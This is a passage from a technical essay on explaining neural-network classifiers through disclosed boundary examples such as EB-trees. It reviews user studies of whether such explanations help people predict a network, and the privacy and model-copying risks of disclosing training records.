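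For the nearest-neighbour rule itself, a pair does determine how much each feature contributes. Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, rewrite such rules as small neural networks with one unit for every pair of stored points from opposite classes. For an A at a and a B at b, the unit computes

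z = (x − m)·w, with m = (a + b)/2 and w = 2(b − a).

z equals the squared distance from x to a minus the squared distance from x to b, so it is positive when x is closer to b. With more stored points, further layers select the pair that determines the label. Since z is a sum over the features, each feature's term is its contribution to the answer.

Suppose the provider discloses an A at (0, 0) and a B at (4, 2), and the user's input is (3, 0). The midpoint is (2, 1) and w is (8, 4). The first feature contributes (3 − 2) × 8 = 8 and the second contributes (0 − 1) × 4 = −4. The total is 4, so the rule returns B. The second feature favours A, but the first outweighs it.

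Bley and colleagues' full method also lets the reference point lie between the midpoint and the origin, which gave more accurate explanations in their experiments. The method takes about as much computation as running the classifier twice.

These contributions explain the surrogate, and the network may work differently. If the network's boundary in this example were y = 1, it would still separate the two disclosed points, but the network would ignore the first feature and label (3, 0) as A. The attribution would then credit the first feature for a label that the network doesn't give. High fidelity makes such disagreements rare, but two classifiers can agree on nearly all real inputs and still rely on different features if those features usually occur together.

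In an EB-tree, the features in this calculation are the entries of the softmax output. The attribution for an image labelled 8 might then show that its score for 8 was high and its score for 6 was low, which the user can already see in the output. Explaining the label in terms of pixels requires tracing the scores back through the network. Bley and colleagues' method builds on a technique designed to do this, but it requires the network's weights, so only the provider could use it.

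## Testing whether people learn the boundary

Wu and colleagues tested the EB-tree on ten people with no experience in machine-learning research or development. The participants found its explanations convincing, but the researchers did not ask them to predict the network's outputs. Other researchers have tested prediction with similar kinds of explanation and found much weaker results.

### Choosing the best path

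For each of the two networks, Wu and colleagues showed participants 100 test images, ten from each class. Each image came with ten paths through the EB-tree: the path the search had followed, two slightly altered versions of it, and seven random walks from the root. Participants had to choose the path that gave them the most insight into the network's decision. They chose the search path 97% of the time for MNIST and 96% for CIFAR-10. Guessing among all ten paths would give 10%, and guessing among the three left after ruling out the random walks would give 33%.

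This is good evidence that the paths look sensible to people, which wasn't guaranteed, because two images with similar softmax outputs can look quite different. But a participant can find the right path without knowing anything about the network. The path for a 7 normally ends at a stored 7, while a random walk usually ends at some other digit, so the participant only has to read the digit and pick the path whose last image matches it best. This works because the network rarely misreads a digit, so participants would probably have scored as high with any equally accurate network, wherever its boundary lay.

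The network probably misclassified about seven of the CIFAR-10 images. Agreement on those seven would have been more informative than overall agreement, but the paper reports only the overall figure. The abstract also claims that the tree gives users "significantly better understanding" of the model. That claim requires a comparison with people who had not seen the tree, and the pilot had no such group.

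### The rule for 2s and 7s

Wu and colleagues also showed the participants the disclosed images on either side of the boundary between 2 and 7. Nine of the ten said they understood how the network told the two digits apart. They concluded that the network labels a digit 2 if the horizontal stroke at the bottom is long enough, and often labels it 7 if the stroke is short or in the middle of the digit.

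To check the rule, Wu and colleagues picked four test images. The network labelled two of them 2 and the other two 7, as the rule predicted. But four images are very few, and these were hand-picked. Even with four random images, a rule that is right only 47% of the time would pass all four checks about one time in twenty.

Another problem is that the rule describes how people write these digits. A 2 usually has a stroke along the bottom and a 7 doesn't. Anyone could propose this rule without seeing the disclosed images, and almost any accurate network would appear to follow it.

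The participants' rule for birds and aeroplanes is more interesting because it predicts mistakes. They concluded that the network was likely to label birds with raised wings as aeroplanes. Wu and colleagues found two test photographs of such birds, and the network labelled both as aeroplanes. To find out whether the wings matter, one would have to compare the network's error rates for all the birds with raised wings and for other birds.

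A proper test of the rule for 2s and 7s would first need to make the rule measurable. For example, a bottom stroke might count as long if it is at least half as wide as the digit. Someone who can't see the network's answers would then apply the rule to every 2 and 7 in the test set, about 2,060 images. The rule would have to predict the network's answers better than reading the digit does, which already predicts over 99% of them on MNIST as a whole.

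The rule can improve on simply reading the digit only when the digit is unusual, such as a 7 with a long stroke at the bottom or a 2 with hardly any. The network made only 56 errors across all ten digits, so MNIST probably contains too few of these cases, and the tester would have to collect or draw more. The most direct method is to lengthen the bottom stroke of a 7 step by step and record when the label changes, then add the same amount of ink elsewhere on the original 7. If the label changes just as often with the ink elsewhere, the stroke has no special importance.

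### What a prediction test needs

One suitable test is forward simulation, in which people predict the network's answers to new inputs. Another is counterfactual simulation, in which people see an input with the network's answer and predict the answer to an altered version. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses a variant in which participants change one attribute of the input to get a different prediction. This variant suits decision boundaries especially well because participants have to find a change that crosses one.

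Hase and Bansal designed their experiments in *Evaluating Explainable AI* to avoid four weaknesses of earlier tests:

- In the forward test, the inputs that people predict are different from the ones with explanations, so an explanation can't give away the answer.
- People first make predictions without explanations, after seeing the same examples, which provides a baseline.
- The network is wrong on half of the inputs, so people can't do well just by giving the true label.
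- People must answer every question. Otherwise, a method that explains only a few easy inputs would look better than it is.

Because the disclosed examples are themselves the explanation, a suitable baseline would be an equal number of randomly chosen training images with the network's labels. If people learn just as much from those, the provider's selection has not helped them. Another group should make both rounds of predictions without seeing any examples, since people may improve through practice alone. Participants should also be able to keep the disclosed images in front of them, as real users would.

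Such a test needs far more than ten people. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, calculated that 50 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 percentage points. By the same calculation, detecting a difference of 5 points would require about 150 per group.

### Prototypes and paths across the boundary

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions from 29 undergraduates, ten of whom took part twice. One network classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

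Their prototype method resembles a disclosed set with a nearest-neighbour rule. It uses a network that stores 40 prototypes per class for reviews and 20 per class for incomes, and gives each input the label of the closest prototype in its representation space. Participants saw that prototype and the features that contributed most to the match. The decision-boundary method edits the input one word or attribute at a time until the label changes. Participants saw up to four of these steps, with the difference between the two class scores at each step. The other methods were LIME, Anchor (which gives a short rule that nearly always leads to the same label) and a combination of all four.

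In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the network's answers and then predicted its answers to new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the network's answers to altered inputs, first without and then with explanations of its original answers. Before seeing explanations, they were right 69.7% of the time in the forward test and 63.1% in the counterfactual test. The table gives the change in accuracy after explanations, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

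| Explanation | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| LIME | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| All four combined | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only the prototype method's improvement in the counterfactual test was statistically significant (p = 0.032). With ten comparisons, that is modest evidence. If none of the explanations had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value this low would be about 28%. The intervals are also wide enough to include useful effects that the experiment was too small to detect.

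Memory may explain why the prototype method's two results differed. In the forward test, participants couldn't look back at the examples, and some said it was hard to remember what they had learned. In the counterfactual test, the prototype was on the screen while they made their predictions. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people see them next to the input. A printed disclosed set would meet that condition only if the user could find the relevant example in it.

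The decision-boundary method had little measurable effect in either test, although its examples differed from the input by only a few edits. In one case, replacing "bittersweet" with "teary" and changing two other words switched the network's label for a review from positive to negative. The explanation showed a different set of edits that also switched the label to negative, and participants could hardly tell whether the two sets were alike in any way that affected the label. One example of a label change gives little information about the rest of the boundary, and people apparently did not infer the rest on their own.

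### Examples chosen for a model of the learner

*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) chose examples by calculating what a learner would conclude from them. Participants saw a photograph and two possible labels, such as "barn" and "flagpole", and predicted which one an image classifier had chosen. Some also saw two training images from each class.

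To choose these images, the method uses a simulated learner that sees only the four examples. Let f(x | A) measure how well the photograph x fits with the two examples of class A, and f(x | B) how well it fits with the two examples of class B. The simulated learner then chooses A with probability

f(x | A) / (f(x | A) + f(x | B)).

If the two values are 0.6 and 0.1, the probability is 0.86. When the classifier's answer is A, a set of examples counts as helpful if this probability is above 0.8. The values of f come from the classifier's representation of the images, so the simulated learner is the same network working from four examples. The experiment tested whether people see the same similarities.

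The analysis covered 631 people, who each made 150 predictions. The classifier was wrong on 100 of the 150 photographs, and for those, people chose between the true label and the classifier's wrong one. The table compares 76 people who saw no explanation with 66 who saw helpful examples and saliency maps of the important parts of each image.

| Share of the classifier's answers that people predicted | No explanation | Examples and maps |
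|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Classifier right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Classifier wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |

Without explanations, people predicted the classifier's answers less accurately than a coin toss would when the classifier was wrong. They seem to have assumed that it would give the same answers they would, which Yang and colleagues call belief projection. The explanations weakened this assumption and made people better at predicting the classifier's errors but worse at predicting its correct answers.

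The overall gain therefore depends on the unusually high share of errors. If the rates in the table applied elsewhere, the explanations would improve people's predictions only for a classifier that was wrong more than about 36% of the time. For one that was wrong 7% of the time, like the CIFAR-10 network in the EB-tree experiments, they would lower correct predictions from about 82% to 76%. A test with many errors is still the right way to find out whether people have learned something about the network beyond the true labels, but it doesn't show how well they would predict its outputs in ordinary use.

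The saliency maps also seem to account for most of the improvement in predicting errors. Yang and colleagues found no significant difference between all participants who saw examples and all those who didn't, whether the classifier was right or wrong. Helpful examples did better than randomly chosen sets when the classifier was right, particularly for unfamiliar classes, but made no significant difference when it was wrong.

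This is discouraging for a fixed disclosed set, because the method used the classifier's answer for each photograph to choose examples that would suggest that answer. A provider that publishes one set for everyone can't tailor the examples to each photograph.

A smaller experiment used the same approach for X-ray diagnoses of a collapsed lung. *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (2021) reports that its eight participants could reliably predict the AI's diagnoses, even after controlling for their own diagnoses. But they decided whether to certify a diagnosis mainly by whether they agreed with it.

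*Proto-lm* (2023) also reports a positive result. People who saw a language model's prototypes predicted its classifications more accurately than a random baseline. But they saw each explanation alongside the text whose label they had to predict, so the prototypes may have revealed the answer without teaching them anything they could apply to a new text.

### When examples make mistakes look reasonable

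People often use examples to judge an answer they can already see. *Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) reports two experiments in which 349 people saw a network's answers with similar training images, and the images made the network's mistakes seem more correct. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey, likewise reports that explanations using examples often made people rely more on an AI's predictions, including wrong ones.

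The likely reason is that the training images closest to a misread digit look like that digit. An EB-tree can have the same effect. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the network labelled a green aeroplane as a frog, and the path through the tree ended at a frog of similar shape and colour. They concluded that the training data lacked similar aeroplanes, which may be right, but they didn't test this by adding such photographs and retraining the network. A user who sees only the two similar images may just find the mistake more forgivable.

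More typical examples might reduce this problem. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested 98 people on handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script they were not expected to know. The network had misclassified half of the 36 test images. With each image, participants saw three training images from the class the network had chosen. One group saw the closest matches according to the network, and the other saw images that resembled the typical member of that class in its most important parts.

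The group with typical examples judged 70% of the network's answers correctly, compared with 65% for the other group. They also took about 13 seconds per image instead of 16. Both groups rated the network's correct answers almost the same, but the group with typical examples was more sceptical of its mistakes. A mistake is easier to notice when the digit doesn't look like typical members of its supposed class.

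This supports adding typical images to a disclosed set of mostly boundary points. Ford and Keane's formula for ranking images uses only the class's typical image and its important parts, not the user's image. If the method ranks all the training images in a class, it would choose the same three for every input with that label, and a provider could publish them in advance. The experiment doesn't show that people could predict the network's answers, though, because they knew each answer before judging it. It also had no group without examples.

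Some evidence suggests that contrasts help people learn. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary explanations of an AI's choice with explanations of how that choice differed from the one a person would probably make. In an experiment with 628 people, the contrastive explanations improved people's later decisions without the AI more than the ordinary ones did. An opposing pair also offers a contrast, but it is between two classes that are close together in the network, and a user may be confusing two others. The experiment also measured skill at the task itself, and someone can get better at recognising birds without getting better at predicting which birds a network will classify as aeroplanes.

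### Feeling that one understands

Asking people whether they understand a boundary is a poor substitute for testing them, though the nine who said they understood the boundary between 2 and 7 may have been right. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate how well each explanation showed the reasons for an answer. On the income data, the prototype method got the lowest average rating of the five, although it was the only method with a significant improvement in the counterfactual test across both kinds of data. Ford and Keane's typical examples improved people's judgements but not their ratings of helpfulness, trust or satisfaction. Preferences were a somewhat better guide in the Bayesian Teaching experiments, where people slightly but reliably favoured helpful examples over random ones.

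Baer and colleagues measured the gap more directly. They asked 200 participants to predict how a simulated AI would classify curves. The AI labeled a curve A if one short stretch of it had a peak and B if that stretch had a valley. A heatmap marked the stretch, but in three of the four groups the marking was partly in the wrong place. Participants practiced for 20 rounds with feedback, then made 20 predictions without feedback.

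| Overlap between the heatmap and the right stretch | Correct predictions | Participants who agreed that they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

Guessing would give 50%, so people in the last two groups had learned almost nothing, yet well over a third of them said they understood the AI. A fourth group, with an overlap of 85%, predicted correctly 62.5% of the time, which was not clearly different from the result with perfect heatmaps. Even with perfect heatmaps, many people scored close to 50%.

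Baer and colleagues also asked participants to state the AI's rule. With perfect heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the answers, but only 12 of these 23 could name the rule. Nine described a wrong rule, and two described none. In the group with an overlap of 85%, 17 people named the right rule, but nine of them predicted less than 80% of the answers. Some of this mismatch may arise because a curve is hard to describe in words. These participants saw heatmaps instead of training examples, but the same mismatch could easily arise with the stroke at the bottom of a 2. Researchers then couldn't conclude from a plausible rule that a participant can predict the network, or from good predictions that the network follows the participant's stated rule.

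## What the disclosed points give away

Publishing training records exposes the people they describe. The provider can't take a record back once users have it, even if they learned nothing about the network from it. Publication can also hurt the provider, because points near a boundary may help a competitor copy the network.

### Whose records end up in the set

If the images in the two EB-trees of Wu and colleagues were patients' records, the average patient's risk of disclosure would be about 1 in 590 or 1 in 420, but the risk would not be spread evenly. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) explain in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* that training pushes the boundary away from the training points, so a record that is still close to it was probably hard for the network to classify. In hospital data, it might be a borderline scan, or the record of a patient with an unusual combination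 of illnesses or a wrong diagnosis. The MNIST tree contained several mislabelled digits, so a provider that disclosed patients' records in the same way might publish some of them with a false diagnosis.

Shokri and colleagues measured how much exposure can vary between training records. They studied a method that explains each prediction by returning the training records that most influenced it, where influence is measured by retraining the model without each record. The models were logistic regressions, which are simple linear classifiers. In one test, they queried each model with its own training records and checked whether the method returned the queried record. If it does, anyone who already has a person's record knows for certain that the person was in the training data. For a hospital's model, this reveals that the person was a patient there.

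The table shows how often this happened when the method returned five records per query.

| Data | Group | Share of the data | Records exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of dogs and fish | Everything | 100% | 24% |
| | Birds | 0.6% | 84% |
| Hospital records | Everyone | 100% | 63% |
| | Children up to 10 | 0.2% | 100% |
| | African Americans | 19% | 66% |
| | Caucasians | 75% | 62% |
| Census records, predicting income | Everyone | 100% | 21% |
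| | Asian and Pacific Islanders | 3% | 40% |
| | Black people | 10% | 16% |
| | People aged 10 to 20 | 5% | 1% |

Small groups were often, but not always, more exposed. The youngest people in the census data were almost completely safe, because hardly any of them had a high income and the model could predict them without relying on any one record. The figure for young children in the hospital data comes from only about four children in each of ten runs. A record seems to be more exposed when the rest of the data predicts it poorly, and such records tend to lie near a boundary.

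### Recovering records that the provider did not choose

Shokri and colleagues also tested an attacker who starts with no records and tries to collect as many as possible through queries. Random queries kept returning the same few influential records, so the attacker switched to inputs where the records already found had no influence. This recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 photographs, but only about 92 of 2,000 census records and 81 of 2,000 hospital records. Each discovery uses up one dimension of the input space, so the attack can find at most about as many records as there are features. The photographs had 2,048 features each, the census records 104 and the hospital records 127. Querying the model with records it had already returned worked better on the tabular data, typically recovering about 8% of the census records and 11% of the hospital records.

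A fixed disclosed set isn't vulnerable to this attack, because no query can make it return a record that the provider did not choose. The attack threatens systems that search the whole training set for each answer, such as the twin systems and nearest-neighbour wrapper boxes described earlier. For privacy, a published list of 100 records is safer than a service that shows five records at a time from a pool of thousands.

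However, an EB-tree needs softmax outputs as well as its list, and those outputs can leak information about everyone in the training data. A model's output tends to favour one class more strongly for records it was trained on. Shokri and colleagues could therefore often guess whether a record was in the training data, especially when the model had overfitted, an attack they call membership inference. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review, reports that Naretto and colleagues found the attack succeeded more often against surrogate models than against the black boxes. Their surrogates were decision trees, so an EB-tree could behave differently, but a provider should test the surrogate separately from the network.

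### Reconstruction from the weights

A provider that releases its network's weights, for instance inside a medical device, may reveal training records even if it publishes none. According to the theory of margin maximisation, a fully trained network's weights can be written as a sum over the training points on the margin. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) used this relationship to search for images that would produce a network's known weights. They recovered dozens of recognisable though noisy training images from small two-class networks, each trained on 500 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10. The good reconstructions were of images on the margin. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) extends the method to more than two classes.

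Training images are harder to reconstruct when the training set is large. Every weight gives the attacker one equation, and every pixel value in every image is an unknown. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Reconstruction*, note that recovery is impossible in general when there are fewer equations than unknowns. The CIFAR-10 network of Haim and colleagues had about 4.1 million weights, while its 500 training photographs contained about 1.5 million colour values. The original LeNet-5 has only about 60,000 weights, fewer than the number of pixels in 80 MNIST images, and a provider would train it on 60,000 images. Haim and colleagues also found reconstruction harder with more training images. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) reports that, with 100 training points, reconstructions improved as the network became wider.

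Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Shen and colleagues studied two-layer networks whose units raise their input to a fixed power. With a power of one or two, the weights determine only a total over the training points, and many different sets of points give the same total. With a power of three or more and enough units, the weights determine each margin point exactly, provided the points are independent and of equal length.

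*No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) shows how false solutions arise in the networks Haim and colleagues attacked. One can often replace a training point with two others, on opposite sides of it, without changing the weights that the sum produces. If the training data leaves some input direction unused, the false points can be arbitrarily far from the real ones. MNIST does, because some pixels at the edge are black in every image.

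This protection depends on the attacker knowing nothing about the data, which is rarely the case. Anyone attacking an X-ray classifier knows roughly what an X-ray looks like. In the experiments of Refael and colleagues, reconstructions got worse as the attacker knew less about the range of the data, so an attacker who knows it well remains a threat. They also conclude that longer training makes a network less vulnerable, but Haim and colleagues got better reconstructions after longer training. A provider therefore shouldn't rely on longer training as a defence.

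The experiments most relevant to medicine are those of Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*. They trained small classifiers on top of large public image networks, using only 100 images for each, which is a common approach when data is scarce. Nearly all of their two-class classifiers were more than 95% accurate on new images. Many of the images reconstructed from these classifiers clearly resembled particular training images, and the best reconstructions were again of images close to the decision boundary.

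The search produces tens of thousands of candidates, most of them useless. Earlier attacks picked out the good ones by comparing them with the training data, which a real attacker would not have. Oz and colleagues instead group similar candidates and take a representative of each group. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) objects that an attacker without the data has no objective way to tell whether a reconstructed record is real. Grouping makes a candidate more plausible but doesn't prove that it shows a real patient.

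A disclosed record leaves no such doubt, because it is exact and the provider has vouched for it. The same kinds of records are at risk in both cases, though. A provider that withholds its boundary records but releases the weights of a network trained on 100 patients may still expose some of those records.

### Copying the network

Anyone who can query a network can label their own inputs with it and train a copy on the results. Shokri and colleagues consider this unavoidable as long as the network is accessible. The provider is therefore concerned with how much the disclosed points would help a competitor copy the network faster.

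Some points near the boundary, such as counterfactual examples, can help a lot in approximating it. Counterfactual examples are inputs altered until the label changes, and Shokri and colleagues cite a 2020 demonstration by Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs that a model can be reconstructed from them. The closest possible counterfactual is especially informative because the line from an input to the nearest point on a smooth boundary meets the boundary at a right angle, so it shows the boundary's direction as well as its position.

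In a simple case, doubling the number of disclosed points cuts a copier's error to about a quarter. Suppose the network labels points A inside a circle and B outside it. Each closest counterfactual gives a line tangent to the circle. With four evenly spaced lines, a copier would draw a square around the circle, with an area 27% too large. With eight lines the error is 5.5%, and with 16 it is 1.3%.

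The advantage shrinks quickly in higher dimensions. For a smooth, rounded region in d dimensions, the error with n well-placed flat surfaces falls roughly as n^(−2/(d − 1)). In 11 dimensions, halving the error takes 32 times as many points. A credit model with a few features is therefore much easier to copy this way than an image classifier, unless the images vary in only a few ways.

An EB-tree's points are far less useful than closest counterfactuals to someone trying to copy the network, because an opposing pair shows neither exactly where the boundary is nor which way it runs. A hundred or so photographs are also too few to train a good competing network. Even when Lee and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 network with 500 images, it was right only about half the time.

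A competitor would gain more from the softmax outputs, which it can get for any input it sends, than from the disclosed points. Without those outputs, it has the tree's points but not the distances that account for most of the tree's fidelity. Cryptographic proofs don't prevent copying from the outputs, because the system of Yadav and colleagues hides the weights but not what the predictions and explanations reveal.

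### Explanations that reveal less of the boundary

Some providers have to explain their decisions even if they would prefer to keep the model secret. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, looked for explanations that are true but give away as little as possible. Their models are sets of rules for rejecting loan applications, not neural networks. A model rejects any application that meets all the conditions of at least one rule.

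Suppose a lender's model has a rule that rejects everyone with an income below $5,000. Telling a rejected applicant this rule would reveal the model's answer for everyone in that income range. The lender could instead say that the model rejects people who earn less than $5,000 and are 20 or younger, which is still true but covers far fewer people. Zhong and colleagues' method adds as many as three conditions that the applicant meets, chosen so that the explanation covers as few people in the training data as possible. If an earlier explanation also fits a new applicant, the method repeats it.

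Zhong and colleagues tested the method on three sets of credit data, with an attacker who could send 2,000 queries and train a copy of the model on the answers. On two of the sets, the copies usually matched the original less well than when the lender revealed its actual rules. Sometimes they were hardly better than copies made without any explanations. The benefit was less clear on the third set. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker with enough queries can always build a copy, so the method only slows the attacker down.

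Honest users also learn less from the longer explanation. A 19-year-old who gets it could easily conclude that their age counted against them, although the model never used age. Zhong and colleagues defend the explanation by pointing out that one could split the original rule into one for younger people and one for older people without changing any decision. The explanation is therefore accurate, but it doesn't help the applicant find out what would have to change to get a different decision.

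A provider can hide the boundary by disclosing typical examples instead of boundary points. If the distances are between softmax outputs, one confident example per class keeps nearly all of the fidelity. This exposes very few people, but it reveals almost nothing to either competitors or honest users about where the boundary is in the input space. A provider who wants to show users the boundary therefore has to accept some of the privacy and competitive risk.

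### Substitutes for real records

A provider could ask people for permission to publish their records. If 60% agreed, it would have to ask roughly 170 people to get 100 records. Refusals would hardly affect fidelity if the approximation uses softmax distances, because other records have similar outputs. With pixel distances, refusals could leave gaps, particularly if people with rare conditions refused more often. Consent makes publication fairer, but the published records are just as exposed, and people who later change their minds can't undo the disclosure.

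Another option is to give each record a privacy penalty and avoid disclosing the most sensitive ones. Wu and colleagues suggest this in a single sentence but did not test it. In the earlier example of six points on a line, the As are at 0, 2 and 4, the Bs are at 5, 7 and 9, and the network's boundary is at 4.6. If the record at 4 is too sensitive and the provider discloses 2 and 5 instead, the surrogate's boundary moves from 4.5 to 3.5. If the provider also replaces 5 with 7, the boundary returns to 4.5. The provider should therefore weigh the privacy of pairs, since replacing one point may require replacing its partner.

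Such weights can also exclude the patients who most need attention. Rare records are the easiest to recognise, so they would get the highest weights and be left out of the disclosed set. Users would then have no examples of how the network treats those patients. Shokri and colleagues describe the same dilemma for minorities, who either face a higher risk of having their data revealed or get worse explanations.

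The provider can avoid publishing any training records by taking examples from a public collection and labelling them with its network. A competitor learns little, because it could have obtained the same labels through queries. With softmax distances, fidelity depends on where the public examples fall among the network's outputs, and a large collection should contain both confident and borderline cases for every class. But public examples don't show what the network was trained on. In Wu and colleagues' example of a network trained without any 9s, a public set could include 9s and make the gap harder to notice.

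Synthetic examples avoid this dependence on existing collections, but they aren't automatically private. Oz and colleagues note that researchers have extracted training images from image generators, so a generator trained on patients' scans might reproduce one. Counterfactual examples, which are made by altering a user's input, can also leak information, and the survey *SoK* (2023) describes a membership inference attack that uses them. Synthetic images can also look unlike anything a user would send, which would make them less useful for visual comparison even if their softmax outputs were ideal.

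In its basic form, differential privacy formally guarantees that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. Refael and colleagues explain that algorithms usually achieve this by adding noise, which makes the results less useful.

No selection of real records can meet this standard. Suppose the algorithm publishes a certain patient's scan with probability 0.3. If her scan weren't in the data, that probability would be zero, and multiplying zero by any finite factor can't give 0.3. A common relaxation allows a tiny probability of failure, such as one in a million, but then the algorithm could publish her scan with only about that probability.

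Differentially private selection can work if the candidates are public and the patients' records only influence which ones the provider picks. For example, the provider could match each patient to the closest public image, add random noise to each image's count, and publish the images with the highest noisy counts. Adding or removing one patient changes one count by one. With ε = 0.1, the noise would typically be about 10, so an image that represents 500 patients would almost certainly stay ahead of one that represents 300. But the noise could easily outweigh a count of three, so the set would again be least faithful for rare cases. The guarantee also wouldn't cover the network, whose labels and distances depend on the patients it trained on. The provider would have to train it with differential privacy too, which can reduce its accuracy.

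### A choice between patients and public images

Suppose a company has trained a network on photographs of skin marks from 40,000 patients. The network decides whether to refer a patient to a specialist, and clinics that buy it can see its softmax outputs. The company wants to disclose 100 photographs, either from its patients or from a public collection.

If the 100 disclosed points are patients' photographs from near the boundary, the average patient has a 1 in 400 chance of being included. But suppose 80 of the patients have a rare skin disorder that is hard for the network to classify, and eight of the photographs are theirs. Each of them then has a 1 in 10 chance, 40 times the average. A rare disorder may also make a person easier to identify.

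The company does not need to accept this for the sake of fidelity. With softmax distances, fidelity depends on the scores of the disclosed photographs, not on whether they show the company's patients, and a large public collection makes it easier to find pairs with scores balanced around 0.5.

Photographs of 100 boundary cases would be a poor sample for showing clinics what the network trained on. A table counting patients by age, skin tone and clinic would describe all 40,000 patients and could leave out very small groups to protect them. The company can look for mislabelled photographs itself before it releases anything.

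The public photographs might still work badly if they came from better cameras and looked unlike those taken in clinics. The company should measure the fidelity of both sets on photographs from clinics, then test whether clinicians who have studied one set predict the network's answers better than those who have studied the other. It can run both tests internally without publishing any patient's photograph. If the patients' photographs do clearly better, the company should ask those patients for consent and replace the photographs of any who refuse with public ones. Otherwise, it should publish the 100 public photographs and the table.
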